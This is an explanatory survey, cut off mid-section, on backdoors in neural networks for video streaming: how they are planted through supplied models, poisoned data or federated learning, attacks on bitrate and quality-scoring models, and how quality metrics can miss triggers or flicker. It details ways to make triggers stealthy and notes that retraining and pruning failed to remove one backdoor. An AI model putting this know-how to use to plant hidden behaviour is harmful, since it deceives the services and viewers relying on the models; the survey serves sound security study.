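# Backdoors that preserve perceived quality in neural networks for video and streaming

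## Backdoors, neural networks in streaming, and what preserving quality means

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone places in a neural network before it is used and that appears only when its trigger is present. The trigger may be a pattern in the input, such as a sticker or a faint texture, or an operating condition, such as a certain kind of internet connection. A neural network is software whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and it is hard to work out from them everything the network will do, so a backdoor can go unnoticed. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations of backdoors to 2017.

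Streaming companies now use neural networks to compress, sharpen and upscale video, and researchers have begun to ask whether these networks could carry backdoors too. A backdoor that visibly spoils the picture is of limited use to an attacker, because viewers complain and engineers investigate, so researchers have become interested in backdoors that "preserve quality". The papers that call their attacks "quality-of-experience-aware" test networks that label still photographs, while work on video compression, upscaling and bitrate selection, which affect what viewers see, seldom uses the phrase.

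### Trigger, clean performance and attack success rate

*ATTEQ-NN* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a face recognition system that identifies anyone wearing the trigger, a special pair of eyeglasses, as an authorised employee.

Suppose a firm installs this system on an office door and tests it on 1,000 ordinary photographs of staff (the figures are invented). The network identifies 968 people correctly, where an honestly trained network would have identified 970, and the firm would not reject the system over so small a difference. Clean performance is how well a model does on inputs without the trigger. For a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels, the usual measure is clean accuracy, which here is 96.8%.

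The attacker instead cares about how often the trigger works. Of 500 photographs of other people wearing the glasses, the network identifies 480 as the authorised employee. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's intended result, is therefore 96%. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class (here, photographs of the employee) from this count, which is sensible because the network should identify the employee with or without a backdoor.

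An effective backdoor, in Guo and colleagues' account, has to do well on both tests: clean accuracy close to that of an honest model, and a high attack success rate. These demands conflict less than one might expect. When the attacker has merely slipped extra examples into the training data, the ordinary training procedure looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\sum_{i} L(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\, \tilde{y}_j)$$

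where f is the network's output and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first sum runs over honest examples x with their proper labels y. The second runs over poisoned examples x̃, which contain the trigger, with labels ỹ that serve the attacker. Nothing in the second sum rewards the network for doing worse on the first. A network with enough capacity can learn to recognise faces and also learn that the glasses mean one particular name.

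The poisoning ratio is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Gong and colleagues note that a high ratio usually raises the attack success rate but can distort the model enough for a detector to tell it from a clean one.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is probably the better-known weakness of neural networks. To make an adversarial example, an attacker alters an input until an honestly trained network gets it wrong. To use a backdoor, an attacker must first change the network itself, then activate the backdoor with a trigger. Replacing a backdoored model with an honestly trained one therefore removes the backdoor, but the new model will still have adversarial examples of its own.

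*Adversarial Attacks on Federated-Learned Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) describes a backdoor in the sense used here, despite its title, because the attack alters the model every user receives.

### How a backdoor gets in

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to supply the model. Training a large network takes data, computing power and expertise that many firms lack. Gong and colleagues give the example of DeepFace, Facebook's face recognition model, which learned from 4.4 million labelled photographs of 4,030 people. Firms therefore pay a cloud provider to do the training, or download a model that a stranger has already trained. An attacker who supplies the model has what Guo and colleagues call "full control", choosing the data, the labels, the penalty function and every setting of the training run. The customer receives and can test only the finished model.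 Less commonly, the attacker does not interfere with training but edits the weights afterwards.

Poisoning the training data gives the attacker less power, because the victim trains the model. In what Guo and colleagues call a corrupted-label attack, the attacker controls both the tampered pictures and their labels. In a clean-label attack, the legitimate trainer assigns the labels, so the attacker has to rely on the pictures alone. Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot by eye, because a reviewer who compares each picture with its label may find nothing wrong.

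The remaining route is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each device trains its own copy and sends the updated weights to a central server, which averages the weights it receives and returns the result for another round. A malicious participant trains the hidden behaviour into its copy and submits those weights. According to Gong and colleagues, the main obstacle is that the honest participants' updates dilute the malicious one in the average.

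The server may also be unable to inspect individual updates. Zhang and Huang assume secure aggregation, a privacy technique that hides each participant's update from the server, including a malicious one. They attack bitrate selection models through federated learning because, they write, it has become a popular way to train them.

All of these routes have plausible counterparts in streaming. A company that licenses an upscaler from a contractor depends on a supplied model. If it trains its own upscaler on clips gathered from the web, it depends on whoever made the clips. A player that learns from viewers' devices receives updates from people the company doesn't know.

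### One video, from encoder to screen

Neural networks can be used at nearly every step between a streaming service receiving a video and a viewer watching it, but adoption varies. As of late 2026, companies use them commercially to lower and raise the resolution of pictures. Learned compression has a published standard for still images but is still at the research stage for video. Streaming services rarely use neural networks to choose the bitrate.

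**Preparing the copies.** A phone does not need 4K, so the service first makes smaller versions of the film. Conventional software does this with a fixed mathematical filter, but Netflix uses neural networks. *Improving Netflix Video Quality with Neural Networks* (2023), the abstract of a conference talk, describes how the company developed them for downscaling and deployed them at scale. Bampis, Chen and Li, in an engineering post on the same work, place this step in preprocessing, before the encoder. Any change the network makes to the picture therefore carries over into every stream the service makes from that copy.

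**Compression.** Next the service compresses each copy with a codec, a method for encoding pictures compactly and decoding them for viewing. In a learned codec, a neural network does the encoding and decoding that engineers would otherwise specify by hand. Still images now have an official learned codec, JPEG AI, which the JPEG committee calls the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end learning. ISO published its core part in September 2025 as *Information technology — JPEG AI learning-based image coding system — Part 1* (2025).

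The committee reports that JPEG AI files are about 30% smaller than those produced by the best conventional standards at the same subjective quality. It has also shown a Huawei phone decoding 4K images in real time, but this proof of concept does not establish that any service sends JPEG AI files to its customers. ISO followed with a file format in April 2026, *Information technology — JPEG AI learning-based image coding system — Part 5* (2026), which covers motion sequences as well as single images.

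Video is further behind, and its current standard, Versatile Video Coding (VVC), relies on conventional signal processing. JVET, the joint team of experts that maintains VVC, still listed neural video coding as an "exploration experiment" in the first half of 2026. In July 2026 MPEG, the international standards group for video and audio, announced a joint call for proposals for a successor, open to both conventional and neural methods. The proposals are due to be evaluated in January 2027, and the group expects to finish a first version of the successor by the end of 2029.

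Industry observers are also cautious. Streaming Learning Center's *AI Video Compression Standards* (2025) found no codec built around AI near commercial readiness in July 2025. Aggarwal (2026), in *Why Traditional VVC Will Outlive the Neural-Codec Hype on Silicon*, expects conventional decoding to keep its position in consumer devices for another decade. That is one writer's forecast, but the standards timetable alone makes a quick switch to neural codecs unlikely.

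**Choosing the bitrate.** The service cuts each compressed copy into pieces a few seconds long and stores every piece at several bitrates. A higher bitrate usually means a better picture but a longer download. The player's adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm picks the bitrate of each next piece using how fast recent pieces arrived and how many seconds of video are in the buffer. If the bitrate is too high and the next piece arrives late, playback stops, which is called rebuffering or a stall.

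Neural networks can learn to make the choice, and large companies have tried them. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained for Facebook's web player. The engineers noticed that the network's choices were close to a linear function of connection speed and buffer level, so they fitted such a function and deployed it instead. In a week-long test on more than 30 million viewing sessions, the function raised average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4% compared with the existing algorithm. Its stall rate was 0.8% worse than the network's, but the engineers could read and verify it.

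*Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes LingXi, a more recent system that keeps its neural network in service but leaves the choice of bitrate to an ordinary algorithm. The network estimates how likely a particular user is to leave after a stall. LingXi simulates playback under different settings, compares the predicted exits, and adjusts the bitrate algorithm's goals to suit that user. When the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou tested LingXi on 8% of its traffic, total viewing time rose by 0.15% and stall time fell by 1.3%.

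These deployments are unusual. Players in production use rules based on download speed, buffer level or both, according to *abr streaming explained* (2026) by Fora Soft, a video software developer. The company says learned policies rarely ship because the network recordings used to train them drift from real conditions, though it names a few vendors, including Bitmovin and THEO, that sell "ML-tuned" options.

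**Enhancing and enlarging the picture.** After the player decodes a piece of the video, a neural network can clean it up. Nokia's *AI boosts Versatile Video Coding* explains that a companion standard to VVC lets the encoder put a description of a neural filter, along with updates to the filter's weights, into the video stream, so the player can run that filter on the decoded picture. Nokia's researchers found an improvement equivalent to a bitrate saving of about eight percent, roughly half of which came from tuning the filter to the particular video.

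For security purposes, a filter that arrives inside the stream is another supplied model, although the player can decline to run it. Wide use still seems to be in the future, since Nokia's *From standards to public software* presents the company's published code as a tool for evaluation and experimentation.

Upscaling, which enlarges a picture and fills in plausible detail, is already a mass-market product. YouTube's *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* announced automatic AI upscaling for videos uploaded below 1080p, starting with conversion from standard to high definition. Creators can opt out, and viewers can still select the original resolution. Bloomberg's *YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos* (2025) dates the announcement to 29 October 2025 and says the feature covers the web and mobile devices as well as televisions.

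The device can also upscale video on its own. NVIDIA's *What Is AI Upscaling?* describes a neural upscaler in its SHIELD TV box that sharpens high-definition video from apps such as Netflix, Prime Video and YouTube. The company that enlarges the picture may therefore not be the one that sent it, and neither may be able to inspect the other's models.

**Scoring quality.** Some networks score images instead of changing them. "No-reference" networks estimate how good an image looks without comparing it to the original, which would suit a service that wants to check what reaches its viewers. Public evidence of commercial use is more limited for scoring than for the other uses in this section. Researchers have nonetheless studied backdoor attacks on these networks, which put the quality scores themselves in doubt. One example is *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models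 via a Scalable Trigger* (2024).

**Recognition.** A machine may also analyze the video, as when a surveillance system searches footage for a face or a driverless car looks for pedestrians. Standards bodies are planning for such uses. JPEG AI is meant to let software classify an image directly from its compressed form, without reconstructing all the pixels, and JVET has a draft technical report on encoding video for machine analysis. For a recognition network, the picture's appearance doesn't matter as long as the network produces the right label.

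It is hard to determine how common all this is across the industry. In a vendor survey, Bitmovin (2026) found that 98% of video teams use AI for video, but that figure does not show at which stage they use it.

### Two uses of "quality of experience"

ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, defines quality of experience (QoE) as the "degree of delight or annoyance" that an application or service gives its user. ITU-T's *LS on revised definition of Quality of Experience (QoE) and new terms* (2016) took this wording from Qualinet, a European research network, and marked it as a working definition. The definition is part of ITU-T's *Vocabulary for performance, quality of service and quality of experience* (2017), which is still in force.

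An earlier definition of quality of experience, from 2007, was the "overall acceptability" of a service as the end user perceives it. Timmerer and Hoßfeld, in *O QoE, Where Art Thou?*, point out that acceptability is narrower, since a service can be good enough to use without users enjoying it much. Jia and colleagues still quoted the 2007 definition in 2025.

A user's delight or annoyance depends on much more than the picture. ITU-T lists the user's expectations, cultural background and emotional state among the influences, and expects the list to grow. The streaming industry interprets QoE just as broadly. *Quality of Experience (QoE)*, a glossary entry from the trade association SVTA, includes failure to log in. ITU-T asks that any assessment of QoE state which factors it includes, and calls an assessment "limited" if it covers only one factor or a small number.

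Engineers who work on bitrate selection routinely use limited measures of the viewing experience. Their scores typically reward a high bitrate and subtract points for pauses and abrupt changes in quality. They leave out the viewer's mood, but they do measure things that affect someone watching the video.

The backdoor papers use QoE in a different sense. Gong and colleagues add a "QoE" term to the objective that shapes their trigger. This term compares a photograph carrying the trigger with the original, using SSIM (the structural similarity index, which compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two images). A small difference counts as high QoE. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also describes its attack on classifiers as "QoE-aware".

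The question in these experiments is whether a person who inspected a photograph on its way into a classifier would notice the trigger. There is no streaming service, playback or ordinary audience. Gong and colleagues report a user study in which participants could not tell triggered images from clean ones, which is better evidence about perception than SSIM alone. But it is still evidence about how natural an input looks, and a reader who knows QoE from streaming could easily mistake "high QoE" for a finding about viewers.

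### Three things that "preserves quality" can mean

The confusion over QoE is part of a wider one. A claim that a backdoor preserves quality may refer to any of three things.

- **Input quality** is how natural an image or video looks once it carries the trigger. It matters to anyone who inspects material on its way into the network.
- **Ordinary service quality** is the quality received by users for whom the backdoor is not active. It is related to clean performance but not identical. Clean performance describes the model, usually on a test set, whereas ordinary service quality describes what reaches people after compression, transmission and display.
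- **Triggered output quality** is the quality of what the model produces while the backdoor is active.

In an invented example, a sports channel buys an upscaling network from a contractor to raise the resolution of its archive of old football matches. The contractor has hidden a backdoor in the network that responds to a pattern in one corner of the frame. The table gives three versions of this example, and in each, the backdoor preserves only one kind of quality.

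| What survives | The trigger in the frame | Ordinary matches after upscaling | Output when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input quality only | A faint grain that nobody would notice | Blurred, because the contractor trained the network carelessly | The picture breaks up into blocks |
| Ordinary service quality only | A bright green square | As sharp as an honest upscaler would make them | The picture breaks up into blocks |
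| Triggered output quality only | A bright green square | Blurred, because the contractor trained the network carelessly | A sharp, natural picture in which one sponsor's name has replaced another's |

The channel would probably reject the network in the first and last versions after trying it on a few matches, because the blur is visible to everyone. The version with good ordinary service quality would pass that trial, but its picture would break down in front of an audience when a green square appeared. The output in the sponsor version is false but looks excellent, which is possible because a picture can look good without being faithful to the source. A patient attacker would want all three kinds of quality: an invisible trigger, normal service for everyone else, and a convincing picture during the attack.

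Not all three apply to every network. A classifier outputs a label, so an attacker has no output picture whose quality could be preserved. In the image-classifier papers, "preserves quality" therefore means input quality, with clean accuracy reported alongside it.

Bitrate selection is nearly the reverse case. Its trigger can be a pattern of network conditions, which nobody looks at, so the naturalness of the input hardly matters. The attack is meant to give the victim poor playback, so it does not preserve triggered output quality. That leaves ordinary service quality, and Zhang and Huang claim that their attack causes more rebuffering for one chosen client with little change for the rest. Codecs and upscalers have pictures as both input and output, so all three claims apply to them, and an attack can succeed on one while failing on another.

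## How perceived quality is measured

A claim that a backdoor preserves quality depends on how quality was measured. Measures range from formulas that compare two pictures number by number to studies that ask people what they see. Backdoor papers rely heavily on formulas, which take little effort to apply. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024), which studies triggers for event cameras (sensors that record changes in brightness instead of ordinary frames), gives the practical reason that datasets are often too large for anyone to inspect by eye.

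Most of these formulas compare a picture with a reference picture, so a score means little without knowing which two pictures were compared. *I2I Backdoor* (2024), which studies networks that remove noise or enlarge pictures, uses SSIM to measure both clean performance and attack success. It measures clean performance by comparing the output for an ordinary input with the true picture, and attack success by comparing the output for a triggered input with the picture the attacker wanted.

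### Comparing one picture with another

The simplest measure is mean squared error (MSE). Subtract each pixel's value in one picture from its value in the other, square the differences and take their average. PSNR puts the result on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

MAX is the largest value a pixel can have. *3S-Attack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in classifiers, uses this formula and treats a high PSNR as a sign that a trigger is hard to see.

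Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the MSE is 0.000025. The PSNR is then 10 times the base-10 logarithm of 1/0.000025, or about 46 dB. The typical change to a pixel is 0.005, a little over one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A change that small would be very hard to see if it were spread evenly over a photograph.

But the average does not show where the changes are. If a block of 7 by 7 pixels turns white in a completely black frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the PSNR is again about 46 dB, yet the white dot is plain to see. *Flashy Backdoor* makes this criticism of MSE, yet describes PSNR as particularly useful where human perception matters. PSNR has the same fault, because its formula uses no information about the two pictures except their MSE.

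Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed measuring damage to structure instead, on the assumption that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene. Their measure, SSIM, multiplies three factors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) gives a general version with an adjustable exponent on each factor. With every exponent set to 1, it is

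$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + k_l}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+k_l}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+k_c}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+k_c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+k_s}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+k_s}$$

Here μ is the average pixel value of a picture, σ is the standard deviation of its pixels, and σ with both subscripts is the covariance between the two pictures. The small constants k keep the fractions stable in dark or flat areas. From left to right, the factors compare luminance, contrast and structure. Structure here means whether light and dark fall in the same places. Software normally calculates SSIM in small windows across the picture and averages the results. Two identical pictures score 1.

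If a copy is slightly brighter than the original all over, only the luminance factor falls, and SSIM stays high. Blurring or noise affects the other factors and reduces SSIM more. Wang's slides on *Image Quality Assessment* show four altered copies of one photograph. All four have an MSE of 225 for pixel values from 0 to 255, and therefore the same PSNR of 24.6 dB, but their SSIM scores range from 0.688 to 0.989.

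Researchers have not agreed on a score at which a change becomes invisible. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes SSIM above 0.49 as high in assessing the stealth of several triggers. Every altered photograph in Wang's slides, even the worst, scores above 0.49.

SSIM also handles small, strong changes badly. If a trigger occupies one corner, most windows contain no change and the average stays close to 1. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten backdoor attacks with a common set of tools. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the DFBA attack uses a small trigger of fixed size that changes some pixels by more than 80% of the full range, while the WaNet attack slightly warps the whole image. DFBA has the better SSIM (0.992 against 0.978), but WaNet has the better PSNR (31.5 dB against 25.3 dB), so either attack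 could look subtler if only one measure were reported.

The measures can also be too severe. *Anti-I2V* (2026) alters photographs in a colour space designed around human vision, to protect them from misuse in video generators. The paper argues that people barely notice these colour shifts, while PSNR and SSIM penalise them. The argument is reasonable, but it also favours the paper's own method, which had an SSIM of 0.80, the lowest of the six methods compared.

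Learned perceptual distance, or LPIPS, is meant to match human judgement more closely. *I2I Backdoor* explains that it passes both pictures through a neural network already trained on photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG, and measures the distance between the network's internal features. These features respond to edges, textures and shapes, so a small shift in a patch of grass need not count as a large error. A lower score is better, and 0 means no measured difference. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* describes LPIPS as better than SSIM at judging texture and style. Scores depend on which network supplies the features, so an AlexNet score is not comparable with a VGG score.

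### Video and whole viewing sessions

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS don't measure flicker when they are calculated frame by frame. Suppose one network makes every frame of a film brighter by 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, and another makes odd frames brighter and even frames darker by the same amount. Unless some pixels are already at the limit of the scale, every frame has a PSNR of about 34 dB in both cases, and the SSIM scores barely differ. The first film looks slightly bright, while the second, at 24 frames a second, visibly pulses twelve times a second. A backdoor could add this kind of flicker without changing any average of single-frame scores.

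VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) is the measure streaming engineers use most for compressed video. Netflix developed it with university partners and published the code. VMAF compares a video with its original using several simpler measurements, then combines them with a model trained on human opinion scores to predict how good the copy would look to viewers. Scores normally run from 0 to 100. According to Fora Soft, services aim for scores in the 90s for premium video, and most viewers don't notice differences smaller than about 6 points.

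*Netflix VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion)*, a guide from a graphics research group at Moscow State University, classes VMAF as a temporal measure. One of VMAF's inputs is the amount of motion between neighbouring frames, but this describes how busy the scene is and was not designed to catch flicker. The final score is usually an average over frames, which can hide a short failure. If a ten-second clip has 240 frames, and 228 of them score 95 while the other 12, half a second of ruined picture, score 20, the average is still 91.

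Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model* describes another weakness in VMAF. Two of its components respond too strongly to image enhancement, so processing such as sharpening can raise the score by more than it improves the picture. This matters for upscalers, whose purpose is to enhance. Netflix responded with a "no enhancement gain" version of VMAF.

In June 2026 Netflix released a new generation of VMAF, which its announcement, *VMAF v1*, presents as a response to known limitations. thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the announcement, lists better sensitivity to compression damage, false bands in smooth areas such as skies, and colour errors, along with an adjustment for viewing distance. Fora Soft advises stating the model and averaging method alongside a VMAF score, because one of the new 4K models has a scale that goes up to 110 instead of 100.

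None of these measures includes pauses in playback. The session scores used in bitrate selection do, and Zhang and Huang give a common form:

$$\text{QoE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} b_n \;-\; \beta \sum_{n=1}^{N} T_n \;-\; \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} |b_{n+1} - b_n|$$

Here b is the bitrate of piece n, T is the stalling time associated with that piece in seconds, and β sets the penalty per second of stalling. The last sum penalises jumps in quality.

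Suppose a player downloads four pieces at 3, 3, 1.5 and 3 Mbps, with one 2-second stall, and β is 4. The bitrates add up to 10.5. The stall subtracts 8, and the drop to 1.5 and the return to 3 subtract 1.5 each, so the session scores 10.5 − 8 − 3 = −0.5. Without the stall, it would have scored 7.5. A player that stayed at 1.5 Mbps throughout, with no stall, would have scored 6.

These scores depend largely on β. At β = 1, the stalled session scores 5.5, nearly as high as the steady one. Zhang and Huang treat β as an adjustable setting and do not state its value. The formula also treats one 2-second stall the same as four half-second stalls, and a stall during the opening titles the same as one during a penalty kick.

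The formula has a larger gap for codecs and upscalers because it uses bitrate in place of picture quality. If a backdoor in a decoder turned a 3 Mbps piece of video into coloured blocks, it would still score 3 points.

P.1203, an ITU-T standard for rating streaming sessions, is more refined. It estimates audio and video quality second by second, adds the effect of stalls, and predicts the rating viewers would give on a scale of 1 to 5. It uses information about the stream rather than the original video, and its simplest mode needs only details such as bitrate, resolution and frame rate. That makes it practical for monitoring millions of sessions, but this mode has the same gap because it does not analyze the picture.

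In opinion tests, viewers rate the quality of video themselves. In a common design, each participant watches short clips and rates each one as bad, poor, fair, good or excellent. Researchers convert these ratings to numbers from 1 to 5 and average them across participants to get the mean opinion score (MOS). Formulas that estimate quality are built to predict scores like these, so a well-run opinion test is the closest thing to a direct measurement.

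A viewing test measures only what researchers ask participants to rate. If participants rate clips without seeing the originals, they could give an excellent score to a football match that shows a false sponsor's name. An average score can also hide a minority who find a flicker unbearable. And people who know they are in a test watch more closely than people at home.

### Whether the scores match what people notice

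In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first large study of whether attacks on image classifiers are really invisible. They implemented ten attacks that make adversarial examples and ten backdoor attacks, in 23 settings altogether. They applied every attack to six image datasets, including photographs, traffic signs and digits, and used 24 measures to score 1,000 altered images for each combination of attack and dataset.

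Senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires, with 30,369 judgements. Each questionnaire showed 20 images or pairs of images, under one of three conditions. Some participants saw each altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. Others judged single images as benign or suspicious after seeing three clean samples from the same dataset. The rest judged single images without seeing any samples.

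| | Side by side | With clean samples | No samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images that participants flagged | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean images that participants flagged by mistake | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| WaNet images flagged | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Images with a square TrojanNN patch flagged | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Strength of rank correlation with PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
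| Strength of rank correlation with SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Strength of rank correlation with LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Most attacks were easy to spot. Backdoors that use a local patch were detected most often, on average roughly 90% of the time in every condition. Backdoors that spread faint noise over the image were detected 70% to 80% of the time, more often than adversarial examples of the same kind. Liu and colleagues explain that a network has to learn the trigger as a distinct feature, so the attacker cannot make the noise very faint.

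WaNet was the exception among the backdoors. When participants had clean samples available, they flagged 17.8% of its images, not far above the 12.5% of untouched images they flagged by mistake.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people without reference images are not easier to fool, because detection rose from 62.2% to 67.9% when the reference images were removed. This conclusion is doubtful because false alarms rose by 11 percentage points, about twice as much as detections. Participants without reference images seem to have become more suspicious of every image rather than better at telling altered images from clean ones.

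The correlations in the table show how closely each measure's ranking of the attacks matched the participants' ranking. A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. When participants compared images side by side, as the formulas also do, PSNR did as well as any other measure. When participants looked at a single image, none of the 24 measures reached 0.7, and LPIPS was slightly ahead. The measures worked better for noise spread over the whole image, where the correlation with LPIPS was still 0.81 among participants who had clean samples.

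Formulas such as PSNR can fail to predict whether people will notice a trigger. WaNet's average PSNR was 33.6 dB, almost the same as the 33.4 dB average for attacks that spread noise, yet in side-by-side comparison participants noticed 28.5% of WaNet's images and 62% of the noisy adversarial examples. An Instagram filter used as a trigger had a PSNR of only 12.6 dB. Participants noticed it 98.6% of the time beside the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time on its own, because a filtered photograph looks like an ordinary photograph. Anyone inspecting a stream of uploaded pictures also sees them without the originals.

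Participants found noise much easier to see on plain backgrounds than in large, complicated photographs, although the numerical scores hardly varied between datasets. A trigger that went unnoticed in tests on busy street scenes could therefore be visible in a cartoon.

Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues inspected the images deliberately, knowing that some were suspect, but they worked quickly, taking a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs. The researchers also tried recruiting through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but gave up because the answers were almost random. They asked participants whether an image had been altered, not whether it looked good, and they used no video.

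In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge 50 bird photographs each, some clean and some with adversarial noise of four strengths. People almost always missed the noise when it changed each pixel by at most 1 step out of 255. They noticed it in a majority of images when the limit was 4 steps, and in over 80% when it was 8.

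These limits set a minimum PSNR of about 36 dB if no pixel changes by more than 4 steps, and 48 dB if none changes by more than 1. Most people therefore noticed noise at the 4-step limit, in images that many papers would call high quality. The noise came from adversarial examples, and a smoother trigger might be harder to notice at the same PSNR, as WaNet's was.

*Sneaky Spikes* (2023) comes closer to video because it used event-camera recordings of hand gestures. It asked 25 people to look for static, moving and changing triggers that had already been assessed with SSIM. In one group, an average of 84% found the trigger, and 96% found it at one strong setting. Visibility depended on the trigger's location and colour. Because participants looked at a series of images, the study provides little evidence about flicker during normal playback.

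The most recent comparison, by Tajalli and colleagues in October 2026, covers four datasets and finds that image measures mostly agree, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 within a dataset. They do not treat this agreement as proof of accuracy, and call the measures imperfect proxies for human perception. Measures built on the same comparison of pixels can share the same errors.

A quality score can depend on whether it is measured on the training images or on the images that later activate the backdoor. The Narcissus attack uses a weaker pattern in the training images. On CIFAR-10, PSNR was 24.2 dB for the training images and 14.9 dB for the activating ones. Scores for the training images alone would therefore give readers little information about what an inspector would see during an attack.

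Some attack papers add a viewer test, as Gong and colleagues did for their trigger. Such tests deserve more weight than a PSNR table, provided viewers see the material an attacker would really use, which for a streaming backdoor is moving video on an ordinary screen.

### When the quality scorer has a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger* examines quality models that an attacker has tampered with, whereas the measures discussed so far were only imperfect. A no-reference model learns from photographs that people have rated, then predicts the mean opinion score (MOS) of a new picture, in this paper on a scale of 0 to 100.

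The output is a number instead of a label, and the researchers wanted to move it up or down by a chosen amount. Let f be the model, x a picture and y its proper score. T(x, αt) is the picture with trigger t added at strength α, which runs from −1 to 1. The attacker wants both of these errors to be small:

$$|f(x) - y| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |f(T(x,\alpha t)) - (y + 40\alpha)|$$

The error on the left is for ordinary pictures, which should receive accurate scores, and the error on the right is for triggered pictures. A triggered picture whose accurate score is 50 should receive 90 at α = 1 and 10 at α = −1.

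The attacker in this study poisons 20% of the training images but has no control over the training itself. The attacker adds a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture, because quality models usually process random crops, which could miss a sticker in one corner. One version of the attack also changes the human ratings attached to the poisoned images, while the clean-label version leaves them unchanged.

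Three models were tested on two collections of rated photographs, LIVEC (1,162 images) and KonIQ-10k (10,073 images). The results for one model, HyperIQA, are typical of how well the backdoor was hidden. Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ranking of the images matches the human ranking, and root mean squared error (RMSE) gives the typical size of the model's errors in points.

| HyperIQA model | Rank correlation, clean images | RMSE, clean images | Average miss from intended shift | Average share of intended shift achieved |
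|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVEC, honest | 0.897 | 9.47 | – | – |
| LIVEC, changed ratings | 0.872 | 9.52 | 8.72 | 63% |
| LIVEC, clean-label | 0.892 | 9.91 | 10.65 | 60% |
| KonIQ-10k, honest | 0.886 | 7.00 | – | – |
| KonIQ-10k, changed ratings | 0.887 | 6.93 | 6.42 | 65% |
| KonIQ-10k, clean-label | 0.885 | 7.00 | 15.19 | 29% |

On KonIQ-10k, the model trained on changed ratings did slightly better on clean images than the one trained on the original ratings. A buyer who compared its scores with human ratings would have no reason to reject it.

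The attacks gave real but imprecise control over triggered scores. The researchers averaged the misses over strengths from 0.1 to 1 in both directions. The average intended shift over that range is 22 points, so an attack with no effect would miss by 22. By comparison, 6.42 is a strong result and 15.19 is a weak one. The researchers suggest that the clean-label attack performed poorly on KonIQ-10k because the model had many more clean images to learn from. Control was also less precise for small intended shifts. WaNet, which was very hard for people to see in Liu and colleagues' study, had almost no effect on the scores.

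The backdoor was weaker with less poisoned data. When the researchers poisoned only 5% of KonIQ-10k and changed the ratings, the average miss for HyperIQA rose from 6.42 to 11.28 points, which is still about half the miss expected if the backdoor had no effect.

The evidence that people would not see the trigger is weaker, consisting of sample pictures and a PSNR at full strength of 30.1 dB on LIVEC and 36.3 dB on KonIQ-10k. These correspond to typical pixel changes of about 8 and 4 steps out of 255, and most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed adversarial noise at those levels. The trigger may be less visible than that comparison implies, because the patterns and photographs differ, but the claim that it is invisible should be tested with viewers.

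Two attempts to remove the backdoor from HyperIQA, both on LIVEC, did not work well. Retraining the model on a fifth of the clean training images increased the attacker's average miss by only about 2 points. Pruning (removing) 40% of the channels in one layer left the backdoor largely intact and made the model's scores for clean images noticeably less accurate.

If a streaming service relied on such a model, the trigger could make a degraded picture score well or a good picture score badly. The experiment used still photographs and did not involve a working service, so it does not show how well the trigger would work after video compression.

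PSNR and SSIM are fixed formulas with no trained weights, so poisoned training data cannot give them a backdoor. But they need the original for comparison, and services often use no-reference models because they don't have it. LPIPS and VMAF also compare a picture with its original, but they contain trained parts. Someone could in principle poison those parts, though the experiment did not test either metric.

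## Triggers optimised to look natural in still images

BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, used a clearly visible white square in the bottom right corner of a photograph as its trigger. Researchers who call their attacks "QoE-aware" instead choose triggers by computer search, scoring each candidate pattern on how reliably it activates the backdoor and how little it changes the picture. The main example is ATTEQ-NN, which Gong and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2022.

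### What the objective rewards

In ATTEQ-NN the attacker supplies the finished model, and so controls both the trigger and the training. Gong and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

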